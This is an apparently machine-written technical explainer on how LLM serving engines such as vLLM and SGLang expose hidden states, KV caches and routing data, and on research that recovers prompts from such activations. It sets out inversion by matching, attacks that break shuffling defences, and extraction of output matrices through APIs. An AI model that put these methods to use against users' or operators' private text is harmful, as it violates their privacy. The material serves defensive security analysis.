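# How serving infrastructure exposes a language model's internal activations: debug endpoints, logging and shared GPU memory

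## Where a model's activations exist while it serves requests

A large language model continues text by doing arithmetic on its weights and activations. Training fixes the weights, which are the same for every user. Activations are intermediate values that the model computes from one user's text while it processes a request. Most people use such models through a hosted service, where a company runs the model on its own or rented servers and users send their text over the internet. Software called an inference engine, such as vLLM, SGLang, Triton or Ollama, collects requests into batches and runs the model on graphics processors (GPUs).

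A host can encrypt a prompt on its way to the server and delete it afterwards, but the engine also computes activations from the prompt. These sit in memory, files and network traffic that the rules for handling prompts may not cover. Someone who obtains the activations can often reconstruct the text from them, which researchers call inversion.

The public evidence for such exposures varies in strength. Some deployed services have leaked users' data. Researchers have produced other leaks on machines they controlled. Engine developers also warn that some settings would leak data if an operator misused them, but these warnings are not evidence that any data has leaked.

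### One request, from text to reply

Suppose a user sends a question to Qwen3-8B, a model with about eight billion weights that anyone can download and host. The engine first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with its number in a vocabulary of 151,936 entries. Token numbers are not activations, but anyone who has them can recover the text because the vocabulary is public.

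Next the engine fetches a vector for each token and passes the vectors through the model's 36 layers. The vector that represents one token at the output of one layer is called a hidden state. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, describes what happens inside a layer. To compute attention, the layer multiplies each token's incoming vector by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares the token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, and adds up their values with weights proportional to exp(q · k / √d), where q is the query, k is a key and d is the length of these vectors. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention, and only from earlier tokens to later ones.

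The first pass, called prefill, processes the whole prompt at once, because the engine already has all its tokens. It produces a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and the engine uses these scores to pick the first token of the reply. During the next phase, decoding, the engine runs one pass per new token, and each pass depends on the result of the previous one. Decoding stops when the model produces an end marker or the reply reaches its length limit. The engine converts the new token numbers back into text and sends the text to the user.

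A decoding pass needs the keys and values of every earlier token, but not their queries or hidden states. The engine therefore stores the keys and values in the KV cache and doesn't retain the rest.

A row of the KV cache belongs to one token but also carries traces of earlier text, because the model computes it from a hidden state that earlier tokens have influenced. Deleting a sentence's rows therefore does not fully remove the sentence's influence. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 600 histories in which a later record replaced an earlier one. After the old record's rows were removed and the later rows kept, the small model Qwen3-4B still answered 74% of questions about the old state of affairs correctly. Recomputing the later rows without the old record lowered the figure to 32.7%. In 520 of the 600 cases, the answer still appeared elsewhere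 in the text, so the later rows mostly preserved the link between facts. The test also measured only the model's own answers, not what an outsider could read from the cache.

### How large the activations are

Two formulas cover most cases:

- hidden state, per token and layer = hidden size × bytes per number
- KV cache, per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for one key and one value. A head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer. Qwen's published configuration file for Qwen3-8B lists a hidden size of 4,096, 36 layers, 8 KV heads of size 128, and 16-bit (2-byte) numbers. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the same layer and head counts.

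One hidden state takes 4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes, or 8 KiB. Keeping the outputs of all 36 layers would take 288 KiB per token. The KV cache takes 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 147,456 bytes, or 144 KiB per token, half as much.

These amounts grow quickly with the length of the text. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the KV cache takes up about 1.1 GiB. At the 128K-token limit in the technical report, it would reach 18 GiB, more than the model's own weights, which take roughly 16 GB. The hidden states of only four layers take up 268 MB for the same 8,192 tokens. Schmitt-Ulms calculates the same figure in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM* and concludes that a server cannot practically return them in the body of a response. Their size gives some protection against careless copying of a whole long conversation, but very little for short text, since a ten-token password produces only 80 KiB of hidden states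 per layer.

Older models stored more per token. Kwon and colleagues calculated 800 KB for OPT-13B, a 2022 model in which each attention head has its own keys and values. In Qwen3-8B, 32 query heads share 8 KV heads, which cuts the cache to a quarter of the size it would be if each query head had its own.

Some recent models replace part of the cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary of earlier tokens that each new token updates. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and Nemotron 3 Super as large models that mix recurrent layers with attention layers. Qwen3.5's recurrent layers, called Gated DeltaNet, hold one matrix for each value head, so the size per layer is value heads × key size × value size × bytes per number. *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model architectures, lists a 2.64-billion-parameter model on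 the Qwen3.5 pattern, with three recurrent layers for every attention layer. Each recurrent layer has 32 value heads, with keys and values of 128 numbers. Its state takes 32 × 128 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 1 MiB, regardless of conversation length (2 MiB if the engine uses 32-bit numbers). By comparison, one layer's share of the Qwen3-8B cache grows with each token and passes 1 MiB after 256 tokens.

This saving makes it harder to delete specific information. Fu and colleagues point out that a KV entry belongs to a known token position, while an entry of the recurrent state mixes contributions from many tokens. An operator therefore cannot remove one token's contribution by deleting a row. Later text may dilute or overwrite an earlier fact, but the operator has no simple way to tell whether it has.

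### Where they sit, and for how long

A GPU has a large main memory and several small, fast memories next to its processing units. NVIDIA's *Writing CUDA SIMT Kernels*, part of a programming guide, classifies them by which threads can access a value and how long it stays valid. Registers hold a single thread's values during one kernel, which is a program that the GPU runs, such as a matrix multiplication. GPU local memory is on-chip storage shared by a group of threads, also for the length of one kernel. (NVIDIA calls this "shared memory" and uses "local memory" for a per-thread overflow area in main GPU memory.) All the processing units share a cache called L2. Every thread of a program can access main GPU memory, where a value persists until the program frees the space or ends.

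A programmer can rely on a value during its lifetime, but the value is not necessarily erased when that lifetime ends. Values that remain in memory after the computation that wrote them has finished are called residual data. Whether they are cleared at each level depends on the hardware, the driver or the engine.

A hidden state passes through all of these levels within a single layer. The kernel copies fragments of it from main GPU memory into local memory and registers, computes, and writes the result back to main GPU memory, where the engine soon reuses the space. The KV cache stays in main GPU memory for the whole request. When Kwon and colleagues served a 13-billion-parameter model on a 40 GB GPU, about 65% of the memory held weights, close to 30% held the state of requests, and a small remainder held short-lived activations. vLLM divides the cache into blocks that each hold a fixed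 number of tokens, allocates blocks to a request as it grows, and frees them when it ends. Because the engine reserves the whole pool when it starts and keeps it while it runs, the GPU driver is not involved when a block passes from one user to the next. A driver that cleared memory only when a program exits would therefore not protect one user of an engine from another.

| Activation | Usual place | Usual lifetime | What prolongs it |
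|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, attention weights and other values inside a layer | Registers, GPU local memory, main GPU memory | One kernel or a few | Absence of clearing |
| Hidden state | Main GPU memory | Until the next layer has used it | Speculative decoding, debugging, extraction to files |
| KV cache | Main GPU memory | The whole request | Prefix caching, copies outside the GPU |
| Recurrent state | Main GPU memory | The whole request | A service that carries it into the next turn |
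| Scores for the next token | Main GPU memory | One decoding step | An interface that returns probabilities |

Speculative decoding and prefix caching can both make a serving engine keep activations for longer. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together, which saves time. Some draft models take hidden states from several layers of the large model as input, so the engine has to keep those vectors after their layers have finished. Prefix caching reuses the KV cache of an earlier request that began with identical text, so the engine has a reason to keep a user's cache after it has sent the reply.

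Activations also leave the GPU. An engine can move KV blocks to the server's ordinary memory (host memory) or to disk, or send them to another machine, for instance when one server handles prefill and another handles decoding. Schmitt-Ulms describes a connector interface in vLLM that supports all these routes. A copy on disk lasts until someone deletes it.

### Ways of sharing a GPU

GPUs are expensive and a single user rarely keeps one busy, so operators share them among tenants, which are users or customers on the same server, engine or GPU. How tenants are isolated from each other depends on which of these they share.

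Requests from different tenants in one engine share the process, the weights and the pool of cache blocks. After each step the engine can drop finished requests from the batch and admit new ones, so the requests that are processed together may change from one token to the next. Only the engine's bookkeeping separates the tenants. A table records which blocks belong to which request, and the attention code reads the blocks listed in the table. If an entry is wrong, the hardware does not block the access, because the whole pool belongs to the same program.

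Separate processes on one GPU are better isolated. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run kernels on a GPU at the same time. Before the Volta generation of GPUs, these programs shared one address space, the range of memory addresses a program can use. NVIDIA states that since Volta, each program has its own. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* describes the address spaces as fully isolated but error containment as limited, so a fatal fault in one program can affect the others on that GPU.

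Under time slicing, programs take turns on the GPU. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide for a common container-management system, and AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* both state that there is no memory or fault isolation between the programs sharing it. Yet NVIDIA also lists address-space isolation among the features of its time-sliced virtual GPUs, which serve whole virtual machines. These statements concern different products, but they also conflict less than they appear to, because ordinary GPU processes have separate address spaces too. The warning is best read as saying that no tenant has a share of memory reserved for it alone, not that any tenant can simply read another's data. However, address spaces govern main GPU memory. The next program to run on a processing unit gets the same physical registers and GPU local memory as the last one, and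 may find data left there unless they have been cleared.

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware itself. NVIDIA says one GPU can be split into up to seven instances, each with its own processing units and its own path through the memory system, including L2 cache banks and memory controllers. Operators can still time-slice within an instance, and tenants who share one that way get only the weaker isolation of time-slicing. Some properties, such as total power draw, remain common to the whole GPU. Fu and colleagues describe a management interface that reports total power draw even while a program runs in a single instance.

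A normal GPU request in Kubernetes gives a tenant a whole GPU, which no one else uses at the same time. The tenant may still share the host machine and network with others, and someone else used the GPU before and will use it afterwards.

### Who could observe them, and through what

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, reviewed 120 studies of hosted-model security and drew boundaries between client and interface, between tenants, and between customer and provider. Their scheme has no class for an attacker with physical access, who matters once hardware is part of the question. For activations, five observers are worth keeping apart:

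- An API client sends requests and receives replies, sometimes with token probabilities, and can time the answers. Anything else the server exposes on the same address is also within reach.
- Another tenant runs requests in the same engine, or code on the same GPU.
- A network neighbour has a machine on the internal network that connects the servers.
- The operator's staff, including staff of a cloud company that rents out the hardware, can log in to the server, read its disks or change its settings.
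- A physical attacker can open the machine, attach probes or measure its power consumption.

Activations can expose text that a provider has promised to delete or keeps from the people who maintain its machines. Staff who may already read every prompt learn nothing new from them. Zhou and colleagues found no cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that a customer could adopt without the provider's cooperation.

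Activations can reach these observers through three main channels. One is debug interfaces left open in production. These are endpoints, switches or dump files that developers use to inspect or change a server's internal state. vLLM's *Security* guide tells operators never to enable the engine's development endpoints in production.

The second channel is logs and stored copies, including files of hidden states and KV blocks on disk or in transit to another server. vLLM's developers describe all traffic between its servers, including KV transfers, as insecure by default and advise operators to put the machines on an isolated network. On a network that outsiders can reach, this default would leak data, though the developers report no actual leak in their advice.

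The remaining channel is memory that tenants share, either at the same time or one after another, at any level from registers to the engine's pool of cache blocks. An observer may only need to run on the same hardware or have a request in the same batch, without access to a debug endpoint or any file.

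## What leaked hidden states reveal

A request's hidden states are a list of long vectors, one per token, rather than text. Researchers used to assume that text could not be recovered from the vectors in deep layers. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) trace this assumption to the beliefs that deep layers hold abstract concepts rather than words and that reversing many layers is too hard an optimisation problem. Some systems rely on this assumption. In collaborative inference, for example, a user's device runs the first few layers and sends only hidden states to a remote server, so the text never leaves the device.

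The failure of early methods gave the belief some support. When Dong and colleagues applied a method from 2020 to the second of Llama-2's 32 layers, it recovered none of the tokens. But this failure does not show that the text is absent, because a better method might still recover it.

In the text-recovery experiments below, researchers worked in laboratories with models they ran themselves. The experiments measure what a leak would reveal, not how often leaks happen.

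### Whether two texts can share a hidden state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that decoder-only transformers, the usual design for chat models, are almost surely injective, meaning that different prompts give different hidden states at the last token. The theorem covers models with a finite vocabulary and context length whose operations are real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness. It assumes that the weights start at random values drawn from a continuous distribution and are then trained for a finite number of gradient-descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1.

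The proof takes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their hidden states as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, which a random draw has no chance of hitting. It is therefore enough to find one choice of weights that separates the prompts. If they differ in the last token, the model can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, one attention head can attend almost entirely to the first mismatch and carry the difference forward. Random starting weights will then separate the prompts with probability one. Training preserves this because a gradient step cannot map a region with positive volume onto a set with zero volume.

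Two vocabulary entries with identical embeddings are an exception because they are indistinguishable, and quantisation, which rounds numbers to fewer bits, can also produce collisions. Nikolaou and colleagues ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no collisions.

The proof also assumes exact real numbers, while servers use rounded ones. A vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take at most 2^65,536 values. Each token from Qwen3-8B's vocabulary of 151,936 needs about 17.2 bits, so beyond roughly 3,800 tokens there are more possible sequences than vectors, and some sequences must share a vector. This matters less when a leak contains a hidden state for every token, because each vector is then needed to identify only one more token. Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm assumes this kind of leak, and they leave efficient recovery from only the last vector to future work.

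### Inversion by matching

A hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. An observer who has the model's weights and knows the text so far can therefore try each possible next token, compute the resulting hidden state, and keep the token whose hidden state matches the leaked one. Repeating this from left to right recovers the whole text.

Suppose a toy model knows five words and represents each as a pair of numbers: no (1, 0), patient (0, 2), has (2, 2), fever (4, 0) and pain (3, 3). A word's hidden state is its own pair plus the average of all earlier words' pairs. The leaked hidden states are (0, 2), (2, 4) and (5, 2). The observer computes one column of the table at a time and marks the match in bold.

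| Candidate | As first word | After "patient" | After "patient has" |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | (1, 0) | (1, 2) | (2, 2) |
| patient | **(0, 2)** | (0, 4) | (1, 4) |
| has | (2, 2) | **(2, 4)** | (3, 4) |
| fever | (4, 0) | (4, 2) | **(5, 2)** |
| pain | (3, 3) | (3, 5) | (4, 5) |

The recovered text is "patient has fever". The observer had to compute only 15 hidden states, although there are 125 possible three-word texts. The observer had to recover the words in order, because the vector (2, 2) corresponds to "has" at the start of a text but to "no" after "patient has".

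In general, the number of candidates to test is the vocabulary size times the number of tokens, rather than the vocabulary size raised to that power. For 50 tokens and the vocabulary of Qwen3-8B, that is about 7.6 million candidates. Testing them all is slow but feasible, and most can be skipped because a language model predicts the next word well.

*Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) reported nearly perfect recovery of prompts by this method for models with public weights. The companion paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), describes how trying likely tokens first cut the search to about 100 candidates per position. With caching, this reduced the time to recover a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

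Requiring an exact match is impractical because GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, which changes the rounding slightly. Thomas and colleagues therefore accept a candidate if the sum of absolute differences between its vector and the leaked one is below a threshold. In the toy example, a leaked vector of (4.8, 2.3) instead of (5, 2) would be 0.5 away from "fever" and 3.1 away from the next candidate, so the answer would not change. Noise or quantisation protects the text only when the error it introduces is comparable to the gap between candidates.

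Thomas and colleagues tried to recover 1,000 web texts, each cut to at most 50 tokens, from the hidden states of Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested six layers, from layer 1 to layer 26. For Gemma, they recovered every text exactly at every tested layer. For Llama, they recovered 100% of the texts at the tested layers up to 16, 99.9% at layer 21 and 99.7% at layer 26. The few failures mostly involved odd formatting or accidentally repeated words, where the search accepted a likely but wrong token before it reached the right one. Smaller tests on prompts of more than 200 tokens gave similar results.

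SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, uses much the same loop and can also use gradients to decide which candidates to try first. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) applies matching to KV caches. When a file stores token IDs beside the activations, as in vLLM's hidden-state extraction, an observer does not need to invert the activations.

### Optimisation and trained inverters

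Dong and colleagues search for all the input embeddings at once instead of testing tokens one by one. They adjust the embeddings by gradient descent until the model produces the leaked hidden states, then replace each embedding with the nearest one in the vocabulary. This works well for shallow layers, but in deep layers the gradients explode, to about 10^12 at layer 8 of Llama-2. Dong and colleagues avoid this by building each embedding from a fixed set of basis vectors. That leaves about 4,000 numbers to find per token in Llama-3, compared with more than 120,000 for the older method, which weighs every vocabulary entry.

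They compared the two versions on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens, scoring token overlap with F1. This score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of recovered tokens that are correct with the share of original tokens recovered. The simple version scored 88.2 at layer 2 and recovered 53% of prompts exactly. The basis version scored 82.6 at layer 8, 75.3 at layer 24 and 56.0 at layer 32, where it still recovered about 4% of prompts exactly.

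So depth hinders this method, although it barely affected matching. Deep layers seem safe in large part because one way of searching is difficult. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) also reports that early layers leak more than later ones. Two of its attacks reach accuracy above 90%, and the third exceeds 50% in most cases. The difference between layers is compatible with the matching results if depth mainly protects against observers who cannot run an accurate search.

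Optimisation also worked on much longer texts. From the middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Dong and colleagues recovered a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens with an F1 score of 86.9. On the 25 longest prompts from each of two health datasets, their best settings scored 97.9 and 96.7. They recovered none of these long prompts word for word. Typical errors were similar tokens in place of the originals, such as "boyfriend" for "friend", and stray fragments of other languages. A reader would still learn what the patient had described but could not rely on every date or name.

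A trained inverter is a separate neural network that learns to translate hidden states into text. It doesn't require the target model's weights, but training it requires texts paired with the hidden states that the target produced for them. Dong and colleagues obtained these pairs by running their own texts through the target. They then trained T5-base, a public text-to-text model, with an added layer that converts the hidden states into a form T5 accepts as input.

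The inverter exactly recovered 61% of short instructions like those in its training data, but was less accurate on longer or unfamiliar text. After training on about 9,500 general prompts, it reconstructed long medical questions from an 8-billion-parameter model fairly well but could not produce meaningful text for coding prompts. Its errors can be hard to spot because the output reads fluently even when whole sentences from the middle or end of the original are missing.

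Hidden states can also expose the reply. The model uses each token's last-layer state to choose the next token, so multiplying that state by the public output matrix gives scores for the next token. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses this step to turn hidden states estimated from physical measurements of a small Llama model into words. Imperfect estimates can work because states for the same word are similar across contexts. Their average cosine similarity was 0.82 when the word matched but the surrounding sentence did not, and 0.60 when both differed. *From Prompts to Responses* (ICML 2026) also treats response leakage from split models as a separate risk.

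### What an observer can do without the weights

Matching requires the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open-weight. If the model is closed, the developer and whoever hosts it have the weights, but an outsider who finds a dump of activations does not. Luo and colleagues make this point about cloud providers, which hold the weights of the closed models they serve. Keeping the weights secret therefore protects users more against outsiders than against the developer or host.

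Companies often build private models by fine-tuning public ones, and leaked hidden states can also reveal which family a model comes from. Dong and colleagues trained small networks, called autoencoders, to compress and rebuild hidden states from one model family. These networks badly distort vectors from unrelated models, so the size of the error indicates whether a model belongs to the family. In a test on 201 derivatives of Llama-3 and 13 independent models, the errors mostly separated the two groups. In a second test, a combination of autoencoders told derivatives of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 apart almost perfectly.

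An observer may know a model's family without having its weights. The table shows how results changed depending on what the observer had. All four rows come from Dong and colleagues and use a middle layer.

| Observer has | Target model and text | F1 score | Exact recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact weights | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 25 long mental-health prompts | 97.9 | 0% |
| A public relative of the model, adjusted to imitate it | A medical fine-tune of Llama-3, prompts from the same dataset | 43.4 | Not reported |
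| Example pairs of a similar kind | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts averaging 26 tokens | 96.9 | 61% |
| Example pairs of a different kind | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, prompts averaging 89 tokens | 65.8 | 13% |

The rows use different texts, so they do not give a strict ranking, but they suggest that fine-tuning disrupts optimisation far more than it disrupts a trained inverter. In another test, Dong and colleagues trained an inverter on Llama-3.1 and applied it to Llama-3 without adjustment. It still scored 78.6 on long mental-health prompts.

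Researchers call inversion without the model's weights a "black-box attack". It requires the attacker to obtain hidden states for texts of their own choosing. Copying one old file from a disk does not make this possible, unless the file comes from a model the attacker can run or a close relative of one. But if an attacker finds an endpoint that returns hidden states for any request, they can collect as many pairs of texts and hidden states as they like, and keeping the weights secret then provides little protection.

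An observer may also want only certain facts about the writer, not the full text. Safety researchers already train simple classifiers on hidden states to detect factual errors, malicious requests or emotion, and an observer with labelled examples could train one to predict such facts. Fu and colleagues used a small, noisy part of a model's recurrent state to predict personal attributes of writers who were absent from the training data. The text need not state these attributes, so removing names and ages from a prompt might not prevent the prediction. Their observer knew the model and had labelled examples from other people, so the result does not show what an observer without either could predict.

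An observer without weights or examples can still learn the length of the text by counting the vectors. They can also see when two requests to the same model began with the same words, because a given opening produces nearly the same vectors each time. They could use this to link several conversations to one customer's private instructions without learning the contents of those instructions.

### Defences that alter the vectors

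A popular defence tries to make hidden states safe to expose by shuffling them. Thomas and colleagues examined three such schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, which let outside parties run parts of a model on shuffled data. Each scheme's designers argued that an attacker would have to try an astronomical number of orderings. If a text has N tokens and each token's hidden state is a vector of d numbers, shuffling the numbers within each vector and then the vectors themselves allows N!(d!)^N arrangements.

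If the numbers within each vector are shuffled, the attacker can still find a match without trying every possible order, by sorting the numbers in both the leaked vector and the candidate's vector before comparing them. Shuffling the order of the vectors does not hide the text either, because only one vector depends on the first token alone, only one on the first two, and so on. The attacker compares each candidate with all the remaining vectors and removes the one that matches. Even with both kinds of shuffling, Thomas and colleagues recovered between 97.6% and 99.9% of texts perfectly, depending on the model and layer.

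The party that runs the computation can still get candidate embeddings to test under STIP and Centaur, even though both also hide the model's embedding table from it. In many model families, the output matrix is the embedding table transposed, and that party already holds a shuffled copy of the output matrix. Where the two matrices differ, it can collect embeddings from repeated requests.

Adding noise gave mixed results. The next table shows tests by Thomas and colleagues on Gemma-2-2B-IT. Recovery is the ROUGE-L score at the layer that leaked most. ROUGE-L measures how much of the original wording survives in order, and identical text scores 1. Usefulness is the model's score on a general benchmark as a percentage of the unmodified model's score. Values slightly above 100% are within the benchmark's normal variation.

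| Change | Recovery, not shuffled | Recovery, shuffled both ways | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Small noise on embeddings (standard deviation 0.01) | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Larger noise on embeddings (0.1) | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector placed before the text | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit quantisation | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

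None of the changes protected unshuffled hidden states, not even noise strong enough to ruin the model. Quantisation can cause collisions in theory, but these results suggest it causes too few to hide much text. Shuffling combined with small noise looked effective, though Thomas and colleagues warn that a better attack might break it.

Dong and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with trained inverters. Quantising Llama-3-8B to 4 bits barely affected recovery. When they used dropout to set 70% or more of each vector to zero at random, the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell close to that of random guessing, yet the recovered texts still closely resembled the originals. Differential-privacy noise that left the model usable also left the inverter effective. Their optimisation method recovered nothing meaningful even at the mildest noise they tried, so a defender who tested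 only against that method would overestimate the protection. Defence is difficult because the model's later layers need the same information as the attacker, so destroying it also damages the reply.

Work from 2026 found more weaknesses in obfuscation. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argue that security shouldn't be measured by the number of possible shuffles. An attacker can submit a prompt that repeats one token, which can make the rows identical, and shuffling identical rows changes nothing. Their full attack targets a KV-cache defence, but they confirmed that the number of distinguishable arrangements also collapses in PermLLM and in an implementation of Thomas and colleagues' sequence shuffling. *DeepInvert* (2026) gives a new method for recovering tokens from obfuscated hidden states. It also notes that secretly renumbering the vocabulary offers little protection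 by itself, because an attacker can match the embeddings with a public set.

It is still unclear whether some other defenses work. *Hidden No More* proposes Cascade, which splits a text's tokens among several parties, and reports that it withstands both the paper's own matching attack and earlier ones. *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)* (2026) mixes hidden states with a secret matrix. If hidden states were random Gaussian vectors, infinitely many combinations of states and matrices could produce the same mixture. But real hidden states from one text are correlated, so the paper tests GELO with a neural network of about 60 million weights, trained to look for structure that simpler attacks might miss. This test is more relevant than counting possible matrices, though it covers only the attackers the researchers trained.

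It is safer for a serving operator to treat hidden states as if they were the prompt. Dong and colleagues recommend protecting the whole computation, for instance with confidential computing, instead of disguising the output of one layer.

### What the operator loses

Leaked hidden states can also reveal details of the model's architecture and origin. The length of one vector is the hidden size, which developers of closed models often keep secret. If the leak covers every layer, it gives the number of layers as well. The autoencoder test can show which public model a supposedly original one came from.

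Hidden states also help with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another. A reply gives the imitator only one word per position to learn from, while a hidden state gives it thousands of numbers at each layer. When Dong and colleagues adjusted Llama-3 to reproduce the hidden states of its medical fine-tune, using about 9,500 general prompts, the F1 score for recovering coding prompts rose from 18.6 to 29.6. The increase shows that the adjusted model had moved closer to the target internally, but it doesn't measure how much of the target's medical ability the model gained. The two models were also closely related already.

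In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) extracted some of these secrets without any leaked activations, using only the ordinary interfaces of commercial services. A model computes its scores for the next token as Wh, where h is the final hidden state and W is the output matrix. The score vectors from many prompts therefore vary in only as many independent directions as h has numbers, however large the vocabulary. Counting these directions gives the hidden size.

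The services did not return full score vectors, but some returned probabilities for the top few tokens and let clients raise the score of any token. The researchers could reconstruct all the scores by repeatedly pushing different tokens to the top. For less than $20, they recovered the output matrices of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to an unknown change of coordinates, and found hidden sizes of 1,024 and 2,048. They also found, but did not publish, the hidden size of gpt-3.5-turbo, and estimated that recovering its whole output matrix would cost less than $2,000.

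OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. One defence the paper proposes is to stop clients from adjusting token scores and reading probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack much more expensive. Such restrictions limit what an outsider can infer from scores, but they don't help if a server exposes h itself. Anyone with enough final hidden states and the matching full scores could solve for W directly, rather than only up to an unknown change of coordinates.

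## Debug interfaces in SGLang and vLLM

SGLang can return hidden states in an ordinary API reply. Researchers use this feature to study how models work, and developers use related tools to find out why new GPU code gives wrong results. According to SGLang's list of server options, all of these tools are off by default. Misusing them, for example by leaving one on in a public service, would leak data.

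### What SGLang's switches expose

| Interface | Default | What SGLang returns or writes | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returned hidden states | Off | A vector for each token it processes, in the API reply | The client, and any proxy or log that handles the reply |
| Returned expert routing | Off | The experts that each layer chose for each token, in the API reply | The client, and any proxy or log that handles the reply |
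| Tensor dumps | No folder set | Values from chosen layers, or from all layers, in files | Anyone who can read the folder |
| Forward hooks | None | Depends on the hook's code | Depends on the hook's code |
| Crash-dump folder | No folder set | Recent requests and GPU core dumps, in files | Anyone who can read the folder |

To get hidden states from SGLang, the operator must turn on a switch when starting the server, and the client must then ask for them in a request. SGLang copies the vectors from the GPU to host memory, turns them into a list of numbers and adds the list to the reply's metadata. Dutch-voyage (2025), in *[FIX] fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect*, proposed a correction to this code, in which an indexing error could attach the vectors to the wrong request in a batch. vLLM instead saves hidden states to files, as its *Hidden State Extraction*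 describes.

Hidden states take up far more space as text than in memory. If each number takes 15 characters, one hidden state from Qwen3-8B grows from 8 KiB to about 61 KB, and a 1,000-token prompt produces a reply of about 61 MB. An operator who monitors traffic could notice replies of that size.

A client normally receives vectors only for its own request, whose text it already knows. But many services add private instructions before the user's text. If the service passes the client's request for hidden states on to SGLang, the client could receive a vector for every token of those instructions. If the model is open-weight, the client could recover the instructions by matching. The client could also train an inverter on its own requests and use it on activations stolen elsewhere.

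Prefix caching may hide part of the private text as a side effect. SGLang doesn't recompute hidden states for tokens whose keys and values are already in its cache. A commenter on Dutch-voyage's proposal warned that sending the same request several times would reduce the prompt's returned hidden states to a single vector. Private instructions are likely to be in the cache because every request starts with them. But an operator can't rely on this, because the first request after a restart would still return all the vectors. The client can also use the number of vectors to infer how much of its prompt was already in the cache, and therefore whether someone had recently sent a request with the same opening.

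Expert routing exists only in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The router's choices are lists of small whole numbers that can carry a lot of information. If a model has 48 layers and each layer picks 8 of 128 experts, there are about 1.4 trillion possible choices per layer. That is about 40 bits per layer, or at most about 1,900 bits per token. By comparison, identifying a token from Qwen3-8B's vocabulary takes about 17 bits.

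The real amount of information is lower, because the choices in different layers are probably related and similar tokens may go to the same experts. Still, an observer with the weights could in principle compute the route for each candidate token and compare it with the leaked one, as with hidden states. The inversion experiments by Thomas, Nikolaou, Dong and their colleagues used hidden states, so they don't show how well this would work. SGLang has a similar switch that returns the selections of the indexer, a component in some models that selects which earlier tokens each new token can attend to.

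### Dump files and hooks

If an operator sets a folder for tensor dumps, SGLang saves values from inside the model while it runs. It saves every layer unless the operator chooses specific ones. With Qwen3-8B, the layer outputs for a single 1,000-token request would take up about 280 MiB on disk. The option applies to the whole server, so a developer who turns it on to investigate one user's bad answer may also save other users' activations.

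A forward hook is a function that runs each time a chosen part of the model produces an output. The operator tells SGLang which parts to watch and where to find the Python code that creates the hook. Because the hook receives the output values, its code can measure, change or save them, or send them to another machine. Installing a hook requires control of the server's launch options, so an ordinary API client can't do it. But an operator might install a hook from someone else's package without reading the code, which would then run inside the server with access to its files and network.

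Other tools can save the same kinds of values, and an operator who checks only the main switches would miss these tools. SGLang has an option for msProbe, a debugging tool for Huawei's Ascend processors, which starts saving data when the operator supplies a configuration file. Developers can also control a separate dumper through environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. The developer fzyzcjy proposed giving the dumper's file output and console output separate variables, with both on by default, so starting the dumper would also send information about the saved values to the console by default. Many operators forward console output to a central log that more people can read.

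FlashInfer, a library of GPU code that SGLang can use for attention, has its own logging. At level 10, it records a description of each call and saves the input arrays before running the call, so the inputs survive a crash. For an attention call, these would include queries and parts of the KV cache. Users set the level with a FlashInfer environment variable, and SGLang has no launch option for it.

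### Crash files and GPU core dumps

Crashes under real traffic are hard to reproduce elsewhere, so operators have a good reason to use the crash-dump folder in production. When SGLang handles a crash, it saves the requests in progress and some recently completed ones. SGLang normally logs no request contents, so this option can put users' text on disk at a company that otherwise keeps none. According to SGLang's documentation, the file also includes the server's options and launch command, so it may contain any API keys the operator passed in that command.

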